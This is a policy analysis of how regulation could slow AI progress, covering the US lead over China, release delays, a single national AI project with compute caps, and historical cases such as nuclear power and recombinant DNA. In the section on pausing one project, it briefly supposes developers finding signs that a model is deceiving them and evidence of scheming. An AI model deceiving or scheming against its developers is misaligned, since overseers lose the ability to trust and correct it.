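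The critics are right that a long American slowdown would hand China the lead. Until China overtakes the United States, slowing American AI delays the world's best AI by the same amount. After that, further American delay affects only who leads. If China depends on American models, the United States would keep its full lead for about the first six months of a slowdown, because both countries would slow down together. The real situation is probably between full dependence and none, since Chinese companies would gradually lose the help of American models as they got closer to the frontier.

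On either assumption, a small delay seems unlikely to end the American lead. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day waiting period would cause a delay of 126 days, which is shorter than the lead. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would cause a delay of about a year, so the United States would either lose its lead or keep only a month or two of it, plus whatever lead its unreleased models provide. ChinaTalk is more optimistic and expects limits like these to use up much of the lead but probably not all of it.

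Parrack thinks that losing some of the lead would matter less than people fear, because the American advantage in chips would remain. He estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. An American company could therefore use up its lead on safety and security, and then match its rival's research with a fraction of its chips. If the rival used 64% of its compute for capabilities research, like the company in Larsen and Dean's illustration, the American company could match it with 18%, slightly more than Larsen and Dean's cap would allow.

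Chips not used for research could also run AI across a country's economy and armed forces. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China.

A Chinese lead would probably also mean a slower takeoff. A Chinese developer working alone would need about 2.6 times as long as an unrestricted American one to cross the same span of capability, according to the slowdown factor formula with 3.5 times less training compute, 1.9 times less research effort and β = 1. This applies only if takeoff is too short for either developer to add many chips. But in that case, who leads can affect how fast the world's AI advances, which the critics don't account for.

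Parrack adds that a slower pace might lose less time than it seems to, because it could prevent setbacks. Forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release have already delayed at least one developer, OpenAI, by weeks to months. Avoiding such setbacks might make up for a short waiting period, but hardly for a year's delay.

### Longer delays before release

A release rule affects the gap differently because American companies can keep improving the models they hold back. Suppose they normally finish a model two months before releasing it, and Chinese models are seven months behind the released ones. Chinese models are then nine months behind the best internal models. Suppose a safety review then adds six months before release.

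If Chinese companies need released American models to learn from, they also fall back six months, which puts them 15 months behind the best internal models and still seven months behind the released ones. If they don't need them, they stay nine months behind the internal models but only one month behind the released ones. The American lead in internal models doesn't shrink in either case, and it might widen, according to ChinaTalk.

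Under a release rule, the world's most capable AI would improve about as fast as before, unless lost revenue slowed American research. The rule can lengthen the impact takeoff, but competition from China limits how much. If the review took a year and Chinese companies kept their speed, they could offer models five months ahead of the best American ones on sale. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that some customers already choose cheaper Chinese models over American ones. ChinaTalk doubts that all the revenue American companies lost would go to their Chinese rivals.

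The U.S. government could also combine a release rule with limits on research inputs. American research would slow, but Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the United States would keep more of its lead than with limits on inputs alone.

### How the lead could disappear sooner

China could pool its chips in one national project. If the United States had nine times China's compute, but five American companies each held a fifth of it and didn't pool their chips, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as the Chinese project. In Parrack's figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so each company would be only about a third faster. None of them could still match the Chinese project with a small part of its chips.

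Export controls could also fail. China depends on chips it buys, rents or smuggles, and an analysis cited by Anthropic projects that Huawei's output will fall to 2% of Nvidia's computing capacity in 2027, according to The Decoder. If China tripled its supply relative to the United States, the 16-fold US advantage would fall to about fivefold, and the corresponding lead would shrink from 13 months to eight. Either smuggling or US policy could cause this. The United States licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

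Even effective chip controls may not prevent China from building one very powerful model. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* points out that a chip shortage hurts a whole industry more than it hurts any single training run, because a country can concentrate the chips it has on one run.

Theft could quickly eliminate the lead. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as other countries can steal finished models or the methods behind them, and he doubts that companies are on course to stop a state's spies without help. He wants a slower pace partly to give them time to improve their security. Lifland and colleagues note that a slower American industry would also have less worth stealing. But a waiting period could make the theft of a new model more damaging, because a Chinese company that had stolen it could use it for research during the 60 or 90 days when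 the American company that built it could not.

The United States might also lose its lead by accident. If officials planned a six-month delay because its lead over China had averaged seven months, but the real lead was four, China could overtake it. Officials might notice late, because developers release models intermittently and a Chinese company could keep its best one secret. Lifting the restriction would not restore the lead immediately, since a new model takes months to train. A careful government would therefore plan a delay well short of its estimated lead, which reduces the time it can gain by acting alone.

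### Whether American rules are enough

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want American rules and talks with China, but they disagree about how much the US can achieve without China. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and most of his proposals are for American law. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so explicitly.

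Amodei's plan includes talks with China, although in September he acknowledged how hard it would be to verify compliance. He also accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own, as Kumari notes.

Lifland expects the safety research to take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. The estimates above support him, since they suggest the United States could delay the world's best AI by seven to 13.5 months before China overtook it. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. One year is possible if Chinese companies depend heavily on American models. Even if Amodei is right that two years would be enough, a delay that long would probably require China to slow down too.

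Domestic rules can still be useful because an agreement could build on them, as Lifland's group proposes. ChinaTalk concludes that its analysis strengthens the case for the United States to regulate without waiting for China.

### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said the two countries could agree on a safety protocol only because the United States was ahead, Axios reported. If he is right, losing that lead through a slowdown might make Washington less willing to negotiate.

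In September the U.S. and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to report to each other.

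Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks, while Trump rejected global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

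Neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to limit how fast its companies develop AI. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the research firm Trivium, argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China's government takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that Chinese progress is the problem. Tom's Hardware reported that the state newspaper *China Daily* was as suspicious of Amodei's September plan as the *Global Times* was, but also supported cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone.

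Export controls help preserve the lead that the United States would use up in a domestic slowdown, but they also give China a reason to see any proposed slowdown as an attempt to hold it back. Washington tightened its controls again days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

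## Whether a single central project would make takeoff more abrupt

The United States could try to protect its lead over China by merging its AI developers into one national project. The project would have more chips than any company has now, so it could advance faster. It would also have a single management, which the government could order to slow down.

### Proposals for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the US government would be running such a project by 2027 or 2028. Its aim would be to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can do. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He argued that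 start-ups can't protect their models from Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command such a powerful technology, and that competing companies would struggle to slow down together when safety required it.

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China also recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, as Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, her criticism of nuclear analogies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argued for more government involvement on security grounds, claiming that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman objects instead to a few rich owners controlling what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. He followed it with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) because readers thought he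 wanted to rescue the companies.

So far the companies remain separate. Sam Altman said in March 2026 that it might be better if the government built AGI, but that nationalisation didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to a Fortune report reposted on SoylentNews. The week before, the Defense Department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The act lets the president make companies accept government contracts for critical goods.

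Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the fullest analysis of whether to centralise. It finds the effect on speed unclear, and tentatively concludes that centralising would be bad on balance because it would concentrate too much power.

### Three developers merge

Suppose three equally good developers each have 100 units of computing power and use 64 of them for capabilities research, the same share as the company in Larsen and Dean's illustration. They keep their results secret from each other, so the best AI improves only as fast as one developer can improve it alone. If the government then merges the three, the new project has 192 units for research.

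The slowdown formula also works in reverse. The project has three times as much training compute as each developer had. Parrack's estimate of how much extra compute speeds up research implies that its research effort rises about 1.75-fold. With β = 1, takeoff speeds up by

$$\sqrt{1.75 \times 3} \approx 2.3$$

A stretch of takeoff that would take one developer a year would take the merged project just over five months, if neither added chips. The speedup is larger than the rise in research effort because the project can reach a given capability with less efficient software, which leaves more of the easy improvements to find. The speedup would be a factor of 1.7 if the extra compute didn't help research at all, and a factor of 3 if it tripled research effort.

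These figures cover only chips. The three research staffs would also stop repeating each other's experiments, and each would bring methods the others didn't know. If combining their methods made software 1.5 times as efficient, the project would gain about two and a half months of software progress, given the 4.5-month doubling time from Chan and colleagues. It would gain less if the companies already learn a lot from one another through published papers and staff who change jobs.

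Part of the gain would come as a single jump. The first model trained on all the pooled chips could use three times as much compute as any of the three developers could have used alone. If effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, that jump equals about five months of ordinary progress. It would be noticeable but smaller than the range of leads that Chinese and American developers already deal with.

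Growth in the supply of chips also limits how much time pooling can save. If each developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, it triples in nine and a half months even without pooling. Pooling chips therefore can't bring any milestone forward by more than that, although sharing staff and methods might save some additional time.

### Capping the merged project

A government could cancel the speedup from pooled chips by capping how many of them the project uses for research. The table applies the same formula to several caps.

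| Arrangement | Units used for capabilities research | Speed compared with one uncapped developer |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate developers, no cap | 64 each | 1 |
| Merged project, no cap | 192 | 2.3 |
| Merged project, 21% cap | 64 | 1 |
| Merged project, 15% cap | 45 | 0.77 |
| Merged project, 5% cap | 15 | 0.33 |
| Three separate developers, 15% cap | 15 each | 0.33 |

A 21% cap slows the project to the speed of one developer. But if the companies were already under a 15% cap and the government merged them without changing it, AI would advance more than twice as fast as before. To prevent this, the government would have to lower the cap to 5%. Like any percentage cap, it would have to keep falling as the project bought chips, and it wouldn't cancel the gains from shared staff and methods.

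Such a cap should be easier to monitor, because auditors would have only one organisation to check. But the government would both run the project and restrain it. Aschenbrenner wants the project to build AGI fast enough to beat China, and officials with that goal would be unlikely to accept a cap of 5%.

### What the public would see

A merger could make AI progress look more abrupt to the public even if capability rose no faster than before. Suppose each of the three developers releases a model every six months, and the releases are evenly spaced. The public then gets a new model every two months, each with two months' progress over the last. If the merged project also releases a model every six months, each release brings six months' progress at once, even under the 21% cap. With no cap, each release brings almost 14 months' progress at the old speed, about seven times as much as before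 the merger.

The project might also release models less often. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Forethought points out that competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, and that a single project wouldn't face this pressure. One reader replied on the forum version that a monopolist would have a strong reason to sell, because it could charge so much. He added that competition could even discourage a launch. If launching a product costs $10 million, and it would earn $100 million for a single seller but nothing for several, each competitor might decide not to launch. He thought this was unlikely, since companies do enter profitable markets in practice.

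One of the essay's writers answered that the project could sell older models at a high price and use its best ones to stay ahead. This seems plausible, since companies already use their newest models internally first, and a project with military aims would have more reason for secrecy. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the senior officials of an AI project to prevent a repeat. If an AI project were that secret, courts and regulators couldn't respond to its intermediate models because they wouldn't know about them.

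Secrecy might affect capability too. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* suggests that a large open-source community with highly capable models could make takeoff slower, presumably because it would find some software improvements before takeoff began. But a secret project would leave that community with weaker models to work on.

Forethought suggests that a central project could train and safety-test the underlying models, then share models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. The public would then see each improvement fairly soon. But the project would share its models only as long as government policy required it, whereas companies competing to develop their own models have to sell them.

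### One project to pause

A single project would be easier to stop. Suppose each of the three developers finds signs that its next model is deceiving it, and each has an 80% chance of pausing. If they decide independently, the chance that all three pause is only 51%, compared with 80% for a single project. A reader of the Forethought essay argued similarly that a central project could investigate a warning sign before going further, without worrying about rival developers.

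The same example shows a weakness of having one project. With three developers, the chance that at least one pauses is over 99%, and a developer that pauses can publish its evidence. One of the essay's writers thinks that strong experimental evidence of scheming would lead other companies and regulators to take the danger much more seriously, and that closing all but one of the leading companies would make it less likely that anyone finds such evidence. The reader doubted that companies would share valuable safety methods with their competitors. The writer later said that two projects would probably be better than either one or six.

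A government could get much of the benefit of having a single body that can halt development without a merger. Forethought mentions a rule that would require companies to get approval from a central body before training significantly more capable AI. Forethought calls development centralised only when a single project does all the initial training of advanced models, though some readers thought regulation this strict also counts. The difference matters for takeoff speed because a licensing body can stop every company without giving any of them three times as many chips. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties, mainly to prevent a dangerous concentration of power.

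The reason for creating a central project would also affect whether its leaders were willing to pause it. Forethought worries that if the government merged the companies to beat China, stopping would become politically harder even with a longer lead. In a scenario Aschenbrenner describes, safety tests give ambiguous results and the project's leaders consider delaying the next training run by three months, but spies report that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. In the three-developer example, the merged project would forgo almost seven months of progress at the old speed if it halted for three months.

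### Bureaucracy and the Manhattan Project

Some people expect centralisation to slow AI down on its own. One reader of the Forethought essay called this the most important consideration, and gave fusion power as an example. In the 1960s many groups were trying different designs and learning quickly. Funders then concentrated on very large tokamaks, which use magnets to hold hot gas in a ring, and progress slowed greatly. Another reader thought the obstacle was that magnets, materials and electronics weren't good enough yet, so research might have centralised because fusion was hard. Defenders of the first view replied that many of today's fusion start-ups use other designs from the 1960s, which researchers could have tested much earlier. Fusion is an example of how a central project can neglect alternatives, but we can't tell from it how much this would slow AI.

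Poor management is a more direct danger. A reader pointed out that a developer's speed depends on many small decisions, such as whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix a failed training run. He argued that a badly run organisation could make less progress than a well-run one with a tenth of the budget. In the three-developer example, the merged project would have to waste two thirds of its chips before it was as slow as one of the original companies. But if the best-run company was 1.5 times as fast as the others and the merged project was only as well run as the others, the speedup would fall from 2.3 to about 1.5.

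A temporary delay could make takeoff more abrupt. Suppose research runs at half speed for six months while staff move to a secure site and agree on common systems. The project loses three months of progress. If it then works at 2.3 times the old speed, it catches up to where it would have been in just over two months. Outsiders would see a lull followed by a sharp acceleration, and might relax during the lull.

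The Manhattan Project supports the idea that governments start slowly. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a possible atomic bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant. His colleague Leo Szilard thought the government's slowness delayed the work by at least a year. The full effort began only in December 1941, months after a British report had concluded that a bomb was inevitable. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be just as late with AI.

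But the Manhattan Project is weak evidence of how a merger would affect speed. One reader pointed out that hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb beforehand, so the project didn't merge an existing industry. Government money might also make less difference now. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US economic output, or about $100 billion a year in today's economy, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Technology companies already spend far more than that on AI.

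### How other countries would respond

If the United States centralised and China did not, the American project could speed up at first and still go through the most dangerous stage of takeoff more slowly. Pooling chips could extend its lead over China by as much as nine and a half months, and the project could later use that time to pause. Forethought accepts this logic but doubts that the lead would grow so much, because China might merge its own developers too, perhaps faster and more efficiently. China might also try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off chip supplies.

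Suppose China also merges three equal developers into one project. Both countries then advance 2.3 times as fast, and the American advantage in chips stays the same. But a seven-month American lead shrinks to three months, because China now needs less time to make the same progress. This applies to a takeoff too short for either country to add many chips. The result is bad for anyone who wants a longer takeoff, since AI advances faster and the United States has less time to pause safely.

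Whether China would respond like this depends partly on how it would interpret the merger. One of the essay's writers thinks that a US government putting everything it has into AGI would convince Chinese leaders that AGI was decisive and that the United States wanted to dominate. A reader suggested that China might interpret a project created for safety differently. The writer agreed, but thought such a project much less likely given how often American politicians talk about beating China.

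Secrecy could also alarm American allies. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how the US government used export controls in June to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, for domestic security reasons. Allied countries lost access too. Leicht argues that if the best AI is strategically decisive and the United States can't be relied on to share it, any reasonable country would conclude that it needs its own. He doesn't think medium-sized countries are well prepared to build one, so they are less likely than China to affect the speed of takeoff.

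An international project would be meant to remove the reason to race. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how governments could develop AGI together. One note in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a plain-English draft treaty. Its author tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable, but published the note as unfinished work.

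Including China would add little speed. If the United States has nine times China's compute, a project combining all the chips in both countries would have only 11% more compute than an American project alone, making it about 8% faster by the same formula. Almost all the extra speed would come from merging the American companies, and a coalition could avoid that speedup too by keeping its developers separate. One reader of the Forethought essay mentioned a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a coalition that would coordinate the building of several AGIs, with each developer training on its own chips in parallel.

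The Forethought essay calls it very unlikely that the United States and China would agree to a joint project. A reader doubted that, if they did agree, either country would rely on the joint project alone. Each could use spies to learn its methods and apply them in a secret project at home, and might put more effort into the secret project than the joint one.

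## What regulation did to the pace of earlier technologies

Most estimates of how much rules could slow AI come from models of a takeoff that hasn't happened. Earlier technologies provide historical evidence, because governments and scientists restrained some of them.

Grace lists technologies that she guesses have great economic value but have advanced or spread much more slowly than they could have, because people worried about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

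The list shows that restraint is common, but not how much of each delay restraint caused. A technology can also stall because it costs too much or few people want it. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) is stricter and counts only cases in which someone had a strong incentive to go ahead and still held back or hesitated. Any such list also leaves out technologies that governments tried and failed to restrain. Matthijs Maas, quoted in the forum post *List #1*, suspects the opposite bias. He thinks we probably underestimate how often people chose restraint, because technologies that nobody deployed are hard to study.

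To tell how a rule affected a technology's pace, we need to know when the rule began, how fast the technology moved before and after, and what happened somewhere without the rule. The six cases below meet this standard to different degrees.

### Nuclear power

In the 1960s, American companies built nuclear power plants in 40 to 60 months. By the late 1970s, the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, compares this record with those of other countries. The costs below are overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, in 2010 dollars.

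| Plants | Months to build | Overnight cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| United States, completed in the 1960s | 40–60 | About $1,000 |
| United States, late 1970s and after | 150–200, sometimes over 250 | Up to nearly $11,000 |
| France, main series of the late 1970s and early 1980s | 65–90 | Rose only modestly |
| Japan | About 48 on average | $1,300–2,400 by the late 1970s, then $2,200–5,700 |
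| South Korea | 50–58, then 72–79 for the newest design | $3,500 for the first plant, $1,690 by 1997, then up to $2,061 |

American nuclear rules changed repeatedly in the 1970s. In 1971, a court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant forced regulators to revise their requirements, which affected 88 reactors already in permitting, construction or licensing. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The changes often applied to half-built plants, so contractors sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, regulators demanded further changes.

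*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) provides the best-known measure of regulation's effect on nuclear construction. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, according to the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the same title. American plants that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and opened afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

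Part of that gap comes from how the plants are grouped. A plant begun in 1972 and built quickly would have opened before the accident and counted as early, while one that was already badly behind would have counted as late. The late group would therefore contain more slow projects even if the accident had changed nothing. Not every project went badly under the new rules, either. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, one of the plants caught mid-construction, took six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt.

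Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that Lovering and colleagues chose their data selectively and left out interest. Leaving out interest helps in judging regulation, because the high interest rates around 1980 then can't explain the 2.8-fold rise. But it also hides part of the cost of delay. Suppose a company borrows $5 billion at 8% and spends it evenly during construction. It owes about $1.1 billion in interest if the plant takes five years and $4.2 billion if it takes 14. At 4%, the 14-year plant would owe only $1.7 billion. High interest rates therefore made delay more expensive, and a utility deciding whether to order a plant had to consider both.

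*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) splits the cost of a standard American plant into 61 items and measures how much each contributed to the increase from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the increase. Pielke links this largely to changing regulations. The government database behind the figures also lists low morale, constantly changing designs and managers preoccupied with inspections as causes, although several of these were reactions to the rules.

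They then studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around a reactor. In simplified form, the cost of each material in it is

$$C = V\left(f\,p + \frac{w}{v}\right)$$

Here, V is the volume of the structure, f the share of it that the material fills, p the price of the material, w the hourly wage and v the volume that a worker installs per hour. From 1976 to 1987, v fell by about 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. At unchanged wages, labour costs per cubic metre would therefore have risen by about two thirds for steel and doubled for concrete. Productivity fell five to six times faster than in construction generally, with a steep drop just after Three Mile Island. That timing points to regulation, but in a survey at six plants, 27% of workers' unproductive time was due to shortages of materials and tools, and those shortages have little to do with safety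 rules.

After assigning each change to its likely causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the containment building's cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with the work. Another 30% or so came from research and design changes, some of them made for safety. Most of the rest came from worsening performance that no rule directly required. The building's direct cost is only 3–4% of the cost of a plant, so these shares may not hold for whole plants.

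Experience in the other countries suggests that organisation mattered too. From 1984, South Korea kept to one design and had a single state-owned company build it repeatedly, while American utilities bought dozens of designs from four competing makers. Berthélemy and Escobar-Rangel (2015) found that standardisation lowered reactor costs in both the United States and France, and that new designs raised them. But repetition wasn't enough to bring American costs down. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within all four standard designs they examined, and that the first plant was the cheapest in three of them. Few outsiders have checked the Asian countries' cost figures, which also weakens that comparison.

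Growth in electricity demand also slowed after the 1973 oil shock, and American utilities were cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island. No new American reactor entered service between 1996 and 2016. Regulation probably explains much of the increase in construction time, but less of the decision to stop ordering plants.

Even then, output was slow to respond. Plants approved before 1977 kept opening, so American nuclear generation more than doubled between the accident and 1990. Other countries kept building, and by 2025 China generated 62% as much nuclear electricity as the United States. American companies did not catch up quickly when they started building again. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost about $7,700 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, partly because a 30-year break had left few experienced workers. This was the opposite of an overhang, because the knowledge needed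 to build reactors decayed during the break, whereas chips and trained models would still exist when a restriction on AI ended.

### Supersonic airliners

In 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission, to protect people on the ground from sonic booms. Concorde, the British-French airliner that cruised at twice the speed of sound, entered service in 1976 and retired in 2003. No supersonic airliner has carried passengers since, so people now cross the Atlantic at less than half Concorde's speed.

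Congress cut off funding for an American rival to Concorde in 1971, before the ban, so the ban can't explain why the aircraft was never built. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* describes the opposition that led to both decisions. In 1964, the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for six months. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%, and the agency received more than 5,000 damage claims. Environmental groups later joined the opposition, along with economists who doubted the aircraft would ever pay for itself.

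Fuel costs, airport noise and ticket prices would probably have kept supersonic travel rare even without the American ban on supersonic flight over land. Only British Airways and Air France flew Concorde, and both were state-owned at the time. The ban confined Concorde mostly to ocean routes, but London to New York is mostly ocean, and no company built a successor even for that route. The Soviet Union could fly its own supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, over a vast territory, but stopped carrying passengers on it after about seven months. The ban did close the large American domestic market to any successor, and a company might have designed a better aircraft for that market.

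The ban on overland supersonic flight has lasted a long time, even though the FAA knew the rule was crude. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency was reluctant to prohibit speed itself but did so because nobody could reliably monitor booms or name an acceptable level. It also expected that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. In 1990 it proposed noise limits for supersonic aircraft around airports, but it withdrew them four years later to allow more research.

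The president didn't order the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land until June 2025. The order set a deadline of December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, but the agency signed its proposal on 30 June 2026. The proposed rule would allow any speed as long as the boom raises pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 18 times as strong. Pilots can meet the limit by choosing an altitude and speed at which the air bends the boom back upwards, as the company Boom Supersonic did with a test aircraft in February 2025.

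The public could comment until 17 August 2026, and the order requires final noise standards by June 2027. The FAA also plans a separate rule on noise at take-off and landing. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reported that the House of Representatives passed a bill with the same aim in March and sent it to the Senate. The 1973 ban stays in force until the FAA finishes its rule.

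Lifland and colleagues likewise treat compute caps as a stopgap until officials can measure the danger itself. The FAA's stopgap has lasted more than half a century, but few companies were pressing to replace it because demand for supersonic travel was weak, whereas AI companies would press much harder.

### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996 and now plant them on more than 90% of the country's maize, soybean and cotton land. Farmers in the European Union grow only one such crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

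The EU approved that maize in 1998. A group of member states then blocked further approvals until 2004, without any formal ban. The United States complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay broke trade rules. But the ruling didn't lead European farmers to plant much more. Since 2015, EU law has let each country prohibit cultivation on its own territory, and more than half have done so.

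The same companies offered much the same seeds on both sides of the Atlantic, which helps this comparison, but the customers were different. Many Europeans distrusted official assurances about food after the mad cow disease crisis of the 1990s, and supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own products. Even a farmer with a permit might have struggled to find a buyer. The seeds were also less useful in much of Europe, because it grows few soybeans and the insect that the approved maize resists does most of its damage in warmer regions. Farmers widely adopted the maize in the parts of Spain where the insect is a serious pest.

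The rules probably held back some planting, but public opinion would have held back much of it anyway, and public opinion also produced the rules. This makes it hard to estimate what the law achieved by itself. Restrictions do seem to last longer when customers agree with them, and that agreement protected these rules even after the EU lost its trade case.

The EU restrained the farming of genetically modified crops far more than their consumption. It still imports large amounts of modified soybeans from the Americas to feed its animals. An AI equivalent would be a country that stopped training models at home and bought them from abroad, which would slow its own companies but hardly affect how fast AI advanced.

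### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, which biologists had only recently learned to do. The group feared that the experiments could create bacteria that caused disease or resisted antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied. In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded. These prohibited a few experiments and required more secure laboratories for riskier ones.

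The moratorium on recombinant DNA research lasted about seven months and covered the whole field, so no unrestricted country is available for comparison. Still, the field's later pace limits how long the moratorium can have delayed it. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer first used the technique to move genes between organisms in 1973. By 1978, the start-up Genentech and its partners had made human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982.

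The guidelines also redirected research, as in the race for insulin. Scientists could clone natural human genes only in the highest-security laboratories, so a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to take its experiment to Porton Down, a British military research site, where the experiment failed. Genentech's partners assembled the insulin genes chemically, and the guidelines didn't apply to synthetic genes. Genentech might have won anyway, since its method had other advantages, but the exemption made that method more attractive. Developers under a compute cap would have a similar reason to look for methods that didn't count toward the cap.

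From the late 1970s, the NIH relaxed the guidelines as the feared harms did not appear. The restraint had worked in the sense that people complied with it, and complying was easy because the restraint was short, few laboratories could do the work, and most of the American ones depended on public grants. No products were on the market yet, so nobody had to give up revenue.

### Encryption exports

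For most of the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Software companies could generally sell foreigners only products with keys of up to 40 bits, while Americans could buy 128-bit versions. A key of n bits has $2^n$ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1995, a French researcher took eight days to find a 40-bit key using spare time on his colleagues' computers. Each doubling of computing power in effect made the permitted keys one bit weaker, much as better algorithms would loosen a fixed compute cap.

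The controls were also easy to evade. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Supporters later printed its code as a book, which the export rules exempted, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages back into a computer. Foreign companies could also sell strong encryption abroad that American companies couldn't. Online shopping then created demand for secure connections everywhere, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the limits.

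Counting from the release of PGP, the export controls lasted almost nine years, longer than the five that Barnett and colleagues give. They slowed the spread of strong encryption among ordinary foreign users, who mostly used whatever came with their browser. Habit and indifference also slowed it, since many Americans who could have encrypted their email didn't bother either. But anyone who cared enough could get strong encryption, including the criminals and spies who worried the government most. Some damage also outlasted the controls. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use the old export-strength keys.

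### Edited babies

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, making changes that their own children could inherit. He had tried to make the twins resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Chinese guidelines already prohibited starting a pregnancy with edited embryos, but carried no clear criminal penalty. In the United States, Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering applications to do this. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and when he was released in 2022, no other scientist had announced the birth of a gene-edited child.

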